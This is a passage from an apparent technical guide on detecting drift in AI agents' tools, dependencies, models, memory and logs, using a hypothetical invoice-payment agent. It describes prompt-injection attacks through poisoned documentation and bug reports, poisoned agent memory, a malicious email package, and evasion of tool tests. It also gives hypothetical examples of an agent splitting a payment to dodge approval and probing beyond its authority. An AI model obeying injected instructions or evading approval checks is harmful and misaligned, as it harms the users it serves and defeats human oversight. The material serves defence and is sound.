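The ranking failed because so few servers had any history of description changes. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, so a 5% selection, or 609 servers, could include nearly all of them. In a separate comparison of two halves of the study, servers with an earlier description change were 4.8 times as likely as the others to have a later one (13.8% against 2.8%). But most of the later changes still came from servers without an earlier one, because there were far more of them.

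About half of the servers whose descriptions changed had joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking. When these are counted, the selection caught only about 10% of the servers that changed.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and the whole registry at regular intervals. About 39 descriptions changed each day towards the end of the study, while checking every server weekly would require about 2,700 checks a day. For a company with a few dozen tools, hashing every definition takes little compute, and people need to read only the definitions that changed.

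The study measured text in the registry, not the live tool definitions that servers send to agents. The accounting supplier could rewrite `find_invoice` on its own server without changing its registry entry. Bharti also has a commercial interest in scanning, and mcpindex.ai now uses both recommended methods. But the main results don't depend on the scanner's private records, and Bharti has published the data and code behind them.

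Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, reports a much higher figure from the same registry. Of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address between versions. This figure is not directly comparable with Bharti's monthly rate of 11.9%, because it excludes servers with only one version and covers up to a year. Kraishan also found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. An approval tied to the name would carry over to the new host, but a comparison with the invoice agent's baseline would reveal the move because the baseline includes the server's address.

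Neither registry study could measure changes to the tools, because the registry does not store tool definitions. Liu and colleagues examined such changes in the version histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The histories do not give a monthly rate either, but they suggest that a company should expect its tools to change routinely.

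Harmless updates can also disrupt an agent's work. Liu and colleagues used language models to imitate the kinds of tool changes they had found, then tested 12 models on the altered tools. GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse than with the original tools. Added and modified tools caused most of the difficulty, while removing tools that the task did not need had little effect. After approving a new version of `find_invoice`, the invoice company should therefore run the agent on a few old invoices before using it on new ones.

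### Ranking changes by authority

If suppliers change their tools this often, reviewers need to know which alerts to read first. They can start with changes that let the agent do something it could not do before. A program can find these by listing what the current configuration allows and removing everything the approved one also allows. For the invoice agent with the new tool and limit, this leaves drafting payments between €5,000 and €50,000 without the clerk, and sending email.

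*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent's recorded actions. It flags an agent that starts, for example, sharing data with outsiders when no recorded approval has widened its authority. The method uses the agent's early actions as the standard. The signed baseline is a better standard for the invoice agent, because the agent's early actions might already include opening the payroll mailbox.

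Such comparisons are easiest to automate when the fields have ordered values. *AgentRiskBOM* gives each agent a level of autonomy and each tool a level of risk, so a program can check whether a change raises or lowers either level. It also records whether the agent keeps logs. Turning off the logs should rank high among changes because it removes the evidence of what the agent does next, even though it gives the agent no new power.

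*AgentRiskBOM* tested its program on records of 13 open-source agents, with up to three random changes to each. The 33 changes included new tools, wider permissions, more autonomy and the removal of approval steps. The program found all 33 and correctly identified the type of each.

The experiment changed only fields that the program compares, so it mainly confirmed that the comparison works. The method also depends on accurate records. If the company has recorded that a tool only reads the ledger, but the tool can also write to it, the ranking will be wrong.

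The risk scores are also uncertain. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", in only 46% of cases. Reviewers can use the scores to help decide which agent to review first, but not to establish that an agent is safe.

Changes to text are the hardest to rank. Deleting the sentence about new bank details gives the agent no new tool or permission, yet it removes one of the main protections against forged invoices. A program can see that the instructions changed, but a person has to read the difference. The invoice company might sort its alerts like this:

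| Change | Effect on authority | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit raised to €50,000 | Wider | Block larger drafts and restore the limit |
| `send_email` added | Wider | Keep the tool off and ask the manager |
| `find_invoice` moved to another host | Unknown | Keep the tool off and ask the supplier |
| Sentence about bank details deleted | Wider in practice | Stop payment drafts and restore the sentence |
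| `find_invoice` description rewritten | Unknown | Keep the tool off until someone reads the change |
| Payment limit lowered to €3,000 | Narrower | Tell the manager |

A record of silent changes may also justify a closer look at a supplier. Kraishan calls a change silent when a server's identifiers stay the same but its description or host changes. Servers with such changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in an automatic scan of their code. But when Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, only 165 were real problems. The association also does not show that silent changes make a server less secure.

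### Blocking, asking and rolling back

Blocking is the safest first response when a change widens the agent's authority, and the company can block only the affected actions. If someone has raised the payment limit, the software can refuse drafts above €5,000 while the agent continues to read and match invoices. The finance manager releases payments only once a day, so a few hours' delay usually does little harm. Blocking an agent that answers customers around the clock would be more disruptive.

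If a program cannot judge a change, such as a new tool description, someone who understands the task should be asked to approve it and shown the old and new text side by side. The tool should stay off until that person answers. Changes that clearly narrow the agent's authority can go into a weekly list so that the manager has fewer urgent requests to read.

KYA similarly lets a company raise a risk weight above its default but not lower it below that default. Under the same rule, the invoice agent's software could accept a lower payment limit automatically and require the manager's signature for a higher one.

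Rolling back works for settings the company controls. If the accounting supplier changes its server, the company can only turn off `find_invoice` or ask the supplier to restore the old version. Before restoring its own settings, the company should save a copy of the changed configuration, because investigators will need it. If the same change comes back after a rollback, someone probably still has access, and the company should stop the agent and find out who it is before restarting the agent.

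A rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has done. Staff need to find the last comparison that matched the baseline and check every payment the agent has drafted since. If the comparison runs just before the evening release, the manager can still hold the day's drafts, but by 02:00 the previous evening's payments have already gone to the bank.

When the manager approves a change, the company records a new baseline so that the alert doesn't repeat. This creates a risk that small changes will add up to a large one, as when an agent gains tools one at a time. For example, the accounting supplier might first ask for the invoice number, then the sender's address, then the subject line and finally the full text of the email.

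The payment limit can grow in the same way. If the manager approves a 20% increase every month, the limit rises from €5,000 to about €44,600 in a year, but each month's comparison shows only the latest 20%.

To make the total change visible, the company can keep the last version that someone reviewed in full and compare every new configuration with both that version and the latest baseline. It could also require another full review once the limit is more than 50% above the last fully reviewed figure. With monthly increases of 20%, that would happen at the third increase, which would bring the limit to €8,640.

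## Changes that leave the recorded definition unchanged

A matching hash shows that the recorded settings are the same as on the day of approval. The invoice agent can still behave differently, because it depends on things that its baseline only names or leaves out. The company does not hold the code on the accounting supplier's server or the model itself. If either changes, the hash still matches because the recorded settings have not changed.

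| Layer | What the baseline records | A change that leaves the hash the same |
|---|---|---|
| Software dependencies | The version of the program behind `read_email` | The program starts with a newer library underneath |
| Tool code | The definition of `find_invoice` | The supplier's server returns a different bank account for the same invoice |
| Model | The provider's name for the version | The provider runs a compressed copy under the same name |
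| Documents and memory | Nothing | Someone edits a note that the agent reads before it drafts payments |

### Software dependencies

Most programs rely on packages, software that other people publish. A developer can require one exact version of a package or accept a range, such as 1.12.3 or newer. With a range, the installer usually downloads the newest version available, so two copies of the same release installed on different days can run different code.

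In August 2025, a package update broke an MCP server for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Oliver Dressler explained in a Lean community chat thread (2025) that `uvx`, which downloads and starts the server, had been updating the server's packages automatically. The fix was to require exactly version 1.12.3 of the MCP package instead of a range starting at that version.

James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found the same problem in the company's lab. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a server on an administrator's workstation. The server's configuration named one fixed release, and nobody changed it for five weeks, but in that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

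A lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, can prevent package versions from changing between builds if the launcher uses it. One community server had a lock file, but the launcher did not use it and chose versions of about 60 packages again each time it rebuilt the server's environment. For one server, the launcher's cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days.

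Each rebuild is another chance to download a hijacked package, which may be online for only minutes or hours and would run with the server's access. In one week, the servers on this workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetches packages from a public registry at every launch, or whenever someone installs or rebuilds the server. The sample is too small and selective to estimate a rate for all MCP servers, but it shows that the problem extends beyond a single badly made project.

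Corelight then fixed each of five servers to an exact snapshot of the source code, installed it once from a lock file, started it without the launcher and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

Frozen software also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. Docker, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, pins each server to one snapshot and has AI models examine every proposed update before a person decides. Docker acknowledges that instructions hidden in the code could manipulate these models.

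The invoice company can freeze `read_email` and `draft_payment`, which it runs itself, and add their installed packages to the baseline. The program that checks for drift should hash the installed files. In Corelight's case, the configuration named the same release in all 15 environments.

### postmark-mcp: one added line of code

A tool's code can also change unnoticed. Suppose the invoice company had chosen the package postmark-mcp for the agent's `send_email` tool. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, a developer copied code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark told The Stack that it had nothing to do with the package.

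The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. Koi reports no other change. The agent would still have called the tool to send a message, received confirmation and continued. The tool definitions would still have matched a recorded baseline.

The version number did change, so a company that had pinned its installation to 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line. But some companies let their software fetch the newest release. Servers set to `@latest` do this every time an agent loads them, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which reports on a whitepaper by the vendor Noma Security.

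Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. These figures are weak evidence of the damage, since one organisation can download a package many times. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads.

The dates don't fit Koi's account of a tool that earned users' trust over months. The developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Snyk published *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) on 26 September. A company that waited two weeks before installing any new release would probably have avoided the harmful version. The developer deleted the package from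 npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

A company can hash a package that it runs on its own computers, but it can't hash the code of a remote service such as `find_invoice`. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that MCP implementations don't require providers to sign versions or keep an auditable record of changes, so users can hardly tell when a provider alters a remote tool. The company can still observe how the tool responds.

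### Recording how a tool responds

A behavioural baseline for a tool is a record of its responses to a set of test inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose a way to make such a record and check a tool against it:

1. At approval, a program generates test inputs that fit the tool's argument format, sends them to the trusted tool and stores the responses.
2. It puts the responses in canonical form and drops fields that normally vary, such as timestamps.
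3. Before the agent uses the tool later, the program draws a secret random sample of the stored inputs and sends them to the tool now in service.
4. It compares each new response with the stored one, scores the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and averages the scores.
5. If the average is too high, it refuses the tool.

When several tools have the same description and only one is genuine, ProbeID selects the tool whose responses are closest to the record. It selects none if the two closest are nearly tied.

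For step 2, Chen and colleagues drop twelve fields, including `date` and `id`. If `find_invoice` returned an invoice's due date in a field called `date`, a false due date would go unnoticed, so the invoice company would have to shorten the list of dropped fields.

The scoring method also affects detection. Suppose `find_invoice` returns four fields (supplier, amount, due date and bank account) and the altered version changes only the account. ProbeID's usual method scores the share of the response that differs, which is 0.25 here. A stricter method gives 1 to any response that isn't identical. It detects this change with fewer tests, but it fails when harmless details vary from one call to the next.

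### How many test inputs are enough

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the number of test inputs needed to pick the approved tool from a group of look-alikes:

m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ)

Here m is the number of test inputs and N is the number of available tools. The margin γ (gamma) is the smallest gap, on the scale from 0 to 1, between the approved tool's expected score and any wrong tool's expected score. δ (delta) is the accepted chance of picking a wrong tool, and ln is the natural logarithm.

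With nine tools and a 5% chance of error, N = 9 and δ = 0.05, so 2N/δ = 360 and ln(360) is about 5.886.

| Margin γ | Calculation | Test inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2/0.25) × 5.886 = 47.1 | 48 |
| 0.1 | (2/0.01) × 5.886 = 1,177.2 | 1,178 |

Reducing the margin to a fifth of its size multiplies the number of tests by about 25. Adding look-alike tools increases the number much less. With a margin of 0.5, going from nine tools to 90 raises it from 48 to 66.

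By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 misses its true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For N tools, the chance that at least one average misses by that much is at most N times this bound. If every average is within half the margin γ of its true value, the approved tool must have the lowest score. Setting ε = γ/2 and requiring 2Ne^(−mγ²/2) < δ gives the formula.

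This guarantee requires that the approved tool be among the N and that the tests be random and independent. It covers a program that always picks the closest tool. Chen and colleagues require twice the margin, or about four times as many tests at the same margin, to guarantee an answer from the version that can refuse.

The invoice company has only one `find_invoice` server, so it needs to know whether that server still behaves as approved. The same formula applies with N = 1. If every response contains a false bank account, strict scoring gives a margin of 1 and requires 8 tests. Scoring by the share of changed fields gives a margin of 0.25 and requires 119 tests.

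A server that returns false responses only occasionally is harder to detect. With 32 tests and δ = 0.05, ProbeID's strict threshold for a tool whose responses normally never vary is √(ln(40)/64), or about 0.24, so it accepts the tool even if up to seven of the 32 responses differ. Chen and colleagues tested changes that affected one input in 20. ProbeID missed these changes on 14 of 22 tools that ran locally, even when it used all its stored inputs.

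That is too lenient for bank accounts. The company could test the tool on old, closed invoices, whose details should never change, and block it after a single mismatch. If the server gives a false bank account for one invoice in 20, 32 random tests would miss the problem about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and 90 tests would miss it about 1% of the time. However, one legitimate correction to an old invoice would also block the tool.

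### ProbeID on real tools

Chen and colleagues recorded 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers and repeated the same inputs eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses, although no server's version number changed. Three of the seven provided weather data, so their responses should change. The responses of a tool that recommends AWS documentation differed increasingly from the recorded ones, reaching the maximum score of 1 after 55 days.

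The other three changed after Chen and colleagues reinstalled the servers at the same versions. The developers had allowed a range of versions for one package, as in the Corelight case, and the wording of some error messages changed. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

Detecting a change after the fact is also easier than setting a reliable threshold for it. Chen and colleagues applied ProbeID's strict check to the final measurements, with at most 32 inputs per tool, and it rejected only three of the seven. Three of the four it accepted had just one test input each.

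In another experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks with calculators, unit converters and similar tools. Chen and colleagues replaced four servers with altered copies that had the same names and descriptions, then sent the agent's calls to the original servers to find out which responses were wrong. They called a task tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
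|---|---|---|
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Wrong responses among calls that could be checked | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The numbers of tainted tasks were the same in three repeated runs, and ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were genuine. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points. The benchmark marked every task as successful even when the agent had received wrong values, so a company that monitored only task completion would not have detected them.

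All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One performed a calculation on an array of numbers that the agent had stored earlier. ProbeID's tests named arrays that didn't exist, so the original and altered tools returned the same error. The other tool converted batches of measurements, and ProbeID could generate only seven different tests for it, none of which reached the altered conversions. Someone familiar with the tools might have written better tests by hand.

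In this experiment, ProbeID used every stored input, up to 512 per tool, in every check, which took 126,428 test calls for the 16 tasks. Strict scoring with 32 inputs left eight tasks tainted and took only 8,412 calls. Chen and colleagues chose this setting after seeing earlier results and ran it only once, so it needs a fresh trial.

### Harm that the responses do not show

An attacker can make a tool respond correctly to most inputs and misbehave on the rest. If the tool responds correctly to a share ρ of possible inputs, m random tests will all miss the problem with probability ρᵐ. A server that gives a false account for one invoice in 100 would pass 32 tests about 72% of the time (0.99³²), even if a single mismatch led to refusal.

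These odds also depend on keeping the tests secret. An attacker who knows the test inputs can return the recorded responses to them and lie about everything else. If every check uses all the stored inputs, the server's operator could learn the whole set. The accounting supplier would see which invoices the company keeps asking about, and could answer truthfully for those while changing the account on new ones.

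ProbeID cannot detect harm that leaves the responses unchanged. It would have accepted postmark-mcp as long as the tool returned the usual confirmation after sending the hidden copy. Koi advised users to search their email logs, which are separate from the tool's responses, for the developer's address. A supplier that keeps a copy of every invoice number it receives would also pass any number of ProbeID tests.

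Testing a tool also means running it. `find_invoice` only reads data, but each test of `draft_payment` would create a payment draft. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such tools in an isolated copy that starts from the same state each time. The recorded responses, like any baseline, are only as trustworthy as the tool was when it was approved.

### The model behind a stable name

The invoice company knows its model only by the provider's name for it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary reasons for a provider to change what runs under that name, including safety updates, new hardware and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The change may also be unauthorized. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times. xAI blamed two of these incidents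 on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes changes within a named model from substitution, in which a provider serves a different model. A service labelled `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` may run in a different configuration from the one somebody evaluated, even though the provider considers it the same model. Methods for telling models apart often average out variation within each model, so they are less suited to detecting changes of this kind.

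A model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing hashes of its answers would produce constant false alarms. Two-sample testing instead compares sets of answers collected on two dates. If answers from different dates differ from each other more than answers from the same date do, and by more than chance would explain, the model has probably changed. Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) applies this method to the text of the answers.

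Chauvin and colleagues use much less text. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word). Some providers also return log probabilities for the likeliest tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token, so −0.5 corresponds to about 61%. These values fluctuate too, so the test repeats the request on both dates and averages each token's values.

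Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.4 and −2.3 in June, and −0.9, −0.95 and −2.1 in July. The differences are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.2, which average 0.35. The program then repeatedly shuffles the June and July responses into two random groups and recalculates the average difference. If only one shuffle in 1,000 gives a difference of 0.35 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the change.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured how often each method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

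| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The overall scores of the top two have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so they do not clearly show which is better. The difference in cost is far larger, and the lower cost makes hourly checks practical.

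Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses customers send requests to, from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They suspected 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but the rate varied widely between providers. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to models whose weights are public.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues counted only very large shifts, so smaller changes could be more common. Their test also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

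The method requires log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only text. It searches for prompts to which the model's two likeliest next tokens are almost tied. At a low temperature setting, a model nearly always chooses its likeliest token, so a tiny change to the model can switch its answer to these prompts. This alternative costs about a thirtieth as much as the methods the paper compares it with.

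A sensitive test can also raise an alarm over harmless differences in how providers run a model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. Its test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, costing cents in provider charges.

The invoice company might prefer the more sensitive test, because even an honest change in hardware or precision could affect how the agent reads an invoice. If the test raised an alarm, the company could then re-run the agent on old invoices to see whether the change matters for this task. A provider that wants to hide a change could still recognise repeated test prompts and answer them with the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites work by Cai and colleagues that found tests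 of this kind unreliable against subtle substitutions.

### Retrieved documents and memory

An agent's behaviour can also change because of something it reads. Help Net Security reports that Noma's whitepaper describes an attack called ContextCrush, in which a programmer asks a coding assistant for help and the assistant retrieves documentation from a poisoned library on Context7, a documentation service. Hidden instructions in the documentation tell the assistant to read files on the programmer's computer and post their contents where the attacker can see them. The assistant's model, instructions and tool definitions could all match their baseline throughout the attack.

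Noma also describes fraud by an insider who edits an agent's long-term memory so that the agent schedules small, regular transfers that look routine. Noma names no company where this happened, but the invoice agent would be an obvious target if it kept notes about suppliers. Someone could add a note saying that a supplier had changed banks and that the manager had already checked the new account.

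The company can separate fixed documents from the agent's working notes. It can hash the payment manual and the list of payment terms, and have a person approve every change to them. Hashing the working notes too would raise an alert every time the agent legitimately wrote one. Hashing and approval also work for skills, files of instructions that some agents load when they need them, because they rarely change.

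The company can record who or what wrote each entry in the working notes and which email or document it came from. It could then trace a note about a new bank account to a supplier's email, a finance clerk or an unexplained edit. The program behind `draft_payment` can also read the account number from the ledger and reject any other account the agent supplies, so a false note could not redirect the payment.

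## Recording traces that can be checked later

The invoice company can compare its agent's settings with the baseline and test the tools and model behind them, but neither check shows which payments the agent drafted last Tuesday. For that, the company needs a trace that records more than the tool name and time of each call. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether a payment draft broke the policy.

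### One complete record

On 12 November, while the limit is still €5,000, the invoice agent requests a draft of €6,200. A clerk approves it, and the company's software records the call:

```
{
  "run_id": "run-1112-07",
  "call_id": "call-04",
  "user": "invoice-scheduler",
  "requested_at": "2025-11-12T10:42:07Z",
  "tool": "draft_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice": "INV-2214",
    "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
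    "amount_eur": 6200
  },
  "config_hash": "9f2c...e41b",
  "policy_version": 1,
  "decision": {"outcome": "approved", "by": "clerk-07",
               "at": "2025-11-12T10:55:31Z"},
  "status": "executed",
  "result": {"draft_id": "D-8817", "at": "2025-11-12T10:55:32Z"}
}
```

The user is the scheduled job that starts the agent every hour. The example shortens the configuration hash, but a real record should contain the full hash.

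| Missing field | Question that nobody can answer later |
|---|---|
| `run_id` | Which email had the agent read before it drafted the payment? |
| `call_id` | Do two identical entries mean two drafts, or one draft that the software logged twice? |
| `user` | Did the schedule start this run, or did an employee start it by hand? |
| `requested_at` | Did the clerk approve the draft before or after the agent made it? |
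| `tool` | Did the policy allow this tool at all? |
| `arguments` | Was the amount within the limit, and did the account match the ledger? |
| `config_hash` | Was the agent running the approved configuration? |
| `policy_version` | Did the €5,000 limit apply, or the €8,000 limit that replaced it in December? |
| `decision` | Did anyone approve the draft? |
| `status` | Did the call reach the payment software? |
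| `result` | Which draft in the payment software came from this call? |

Records of calls may not show why the agent made them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, imagine a programmer's agent that reads a bug report containing hidden instructions. The agent leaks the programmer's credentials and destroys the project's history, but the log shows only a series of tool calls that look legitimate. The invoice company should also keep the text that `read_email` returned, because a forged invoice would appear there.

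### What a later verdict requires

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set five requirements for a record that can support a verdict on what an agent did:

| Requirement | What the invoice company must be able to establish |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, including the amount and account of each draft |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around each action, including refusals, retries and approvals |
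| Policy checkability | Whether each call complied with the policy |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what set the call in motion, from the person to the tool |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record |

A log can be measured separately for how many relevant actions it includes and how much of each action a reader can reconstruct. Suppose an invoice agent's log lists all 200 drafts from one week but records only the tool's name for each. If reconstructing a draft takes five fields, including the tool's name, the log covers 100% of the actions but holds only 20% of the necessary detail.

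Refusals and retries can change the meaning of a successful call. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. A log of only successful calls would show one ordinary email. The invoice agent might request a draft of €6,200, be refused, and then make two drafts of €3,100 each. Without a record of the refusal, a reviewer would see two payments below the limit and no sign that the agent had split one invoice to avoid the clerk.

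Checking a log against a rule can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell, which makes the result undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always undecidable if none of the relevant entries holds a field the rule needs, however many calls the company logs. For example, ten thousand records without account numbers can't show whether the agent paid only accounts in the ledger. The checking program must then report "undecidable", because "no violation found" would be misleading.

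A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains no approval for a €6,200 draft, either the clerk never approved it or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but they regard the problem as unsolved. The invoice company could at least record when its software sends the clerk an approval request, so that an unanswered request is visible.

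These requirements cover only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules to future work.

### Requested calls and actual effects

A tool call is only a request. The policy check may refuse it, the tool may return an error, or the connection may drop. Each record therefore needs one of five statuses:

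| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The agent has requested the call, and the log holds no outcome yet | A draft of €6,200 is waiting for the clerk |
| Executed | The tool reported success | The payment software returned a draft number |
| Failed | The tool reported an error and made no change | The account number had a digit missing |
| Blocked | A policy check or a person refused the call before it reached the tool | The agent asked to open the payroll mailbox |
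| Unknown | The call may have reached the tool, but no reliable answer came back | The connection dropped after the software sent the draft |

A blocked call can still be an unauthorized tool call. Ten blocked attempts to open a payroll mailbox do no harm, but they show that the agent keeps trying to exceed its authority.

The software should write one entry before it sends a call and another when the outcome arrives. If it wrote nothing until the outcome arrived, a crash in between would leave no record of a payment draft. KYA has separate `tool_call` and `tool_result` entries, but Quadri also uses a `tool_result` entry to record that the policy check rejected a call. A program that counted every `tool_result` entry as an executed call would overcount, so the status needs its own field.

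The unknown status causes the most trouble with payments. If the agent repeats a draft after a dropped connection, the supplier may receive the money twice. The company can send `call_id` with each request so that the payment software recognises a repeat. It can also look up the `call_id` later and add an entry that changes the status to executed or failed.

Even "executed" means only that the tool reported success. The altered postmark-mcp package sent a hidden copy of every email, but an agent using it would have received the usual confirmation. The company needs a separate record to establish what happened, such as the payment software's own list of drafts.

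### A log that reveals edits

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence of a forbidden call. KYA makes such edits detectable by adding a code to each entry. It computes the code with HMAC, a standard method that combines a hash function with a secret key:

hᵢ = HMAC(K, hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of the new entry in canonical form, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's code, K is the secret key, and ‖ means that the program joins the two texts. The process has four steps:

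1. The program starts each run's chain from a fixed value, since the first entry has no predecessor.
2. It joins the previous code to the new entry and computes the new code with the secret key.
3. It stores the entry, the previous code and the new code.
4. To verify the log, someone with the key recomputes every code and compares it with the stored one.

With invented four-character codes, part of the invoice agent's log might look like this:

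| Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a draft of €6,200 | 03fa | a41c |
| Clerk approves the draft | a41c | 7be0 |
| Payment software returns draft D-8817 | 7be0 | 19d5 |

If an intruder changes €6,200 to €4,200, the verifier recomputes the code for that entry and gets something other than a41c. The intruder can't produce a matching code without the key. If the intruder deletes the clerk's approval instead, the last entry still lists 7be0 as its previous code, but the entry now before it has the code a41c. With an ordinary hash and no key, the intruder could hide either change by recomputing every code from the edited entry onward.

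KYA reports an altered entry and a broken link as different kinds of tampering. It reports a third result, a "clean cut", when the start of a chain is missing because the company deleted entries at the end of their retention period. An intruder who deletes the start of a chain might leave a similar gap, so the company should compare each clean cut with its deletion schedule.

Two programs writing at the same time could also split a chain by building on the same previous code. KYA uses database locks to prevent this. In Quadri's load test with 20 simultaneous writers, every chain passed verification.

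### Missing events and forged entries

A chain protects only the entries that the software wrote, so if the software never recorded a call, every code will still match. Deleting the last few entries of a run leaves a shorter but valid chain. Because KYA keeps a separate chain for each run, someone could also delete a whole run without breaking any other chain. The company can detect such deletions by ending each run with an entry that gives the number of calls, and by keeping a separate list of all runs.

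Anyone who holds the key can forge a complete chain, including the operator and any auditor who receives the key to verify the log. Quadri acknowledges that KYA can't yet prevent forgery by a single party, but elsewhere claims, in a hypothetical example, that even the operator can't rewrite the record. If the company never sets a key, KYA creates a random one for each process and gives a single warning. Once the process ends, nobody can verify its chains unless someone has saved the key.

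Nian and colleagues grade logs from 0 to 3 by how well they resist tampering. Anyone can alter a level 0 log unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures. KYA's chain falls between levels 2 and 3 because it uses a secret key, but an auditor needs the same key to verify the entries. With digital signatures, the auditor needs only a public key, which can't be used to create entries. The company could still sign a false history.

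To address this problem with outside anchoring, the company's software could send each run's latest code to an outside organisation every evening, before the finance manager releases the payments. It could use a public transparency log such as the Sigstore project's Rekor, which accepts new entries but makes removals detectable. Or it could use an RFC 3161 timestamping service, which signs the code together with the time. Neither receives the payment details. If the company later rewrites an entry, the recomputed code won't match the one it sent.

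Quadri lists both options as future work for KYA, and customers who need outside verification currently publish the codes themselves. Anchoring doesn't protect entries written since the last code was published, and it doesn't make a false entry true. Similarly, Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

### What Aegis measured

Nian and colleagues draw their figures on live checking from Aegis, a program that two of them helped to develop. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how the program pauses each tool call before it runs, extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns associated with attacks or data leaks, and then checks the call against the company's policy. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a chained log. It waits up to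 five minutes for the reviewer, which would be too short if the invoice company's clerk were away.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled. Eleven tried to insert database commands, 11 tried to manipulate the model with hidden instructions, and the rest included attempts to run system commands or open sensitive files. Aegis also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

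The attacks came from documented techniques that Aegis's patterns largely cover, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle new ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unfamiliar variants. A payment draft to a fraudster's account could contain only a valid account number and an ordinary amount, so text patterns wouldn't catch it. The invoice company would need a rule that compares the account with the ledger.

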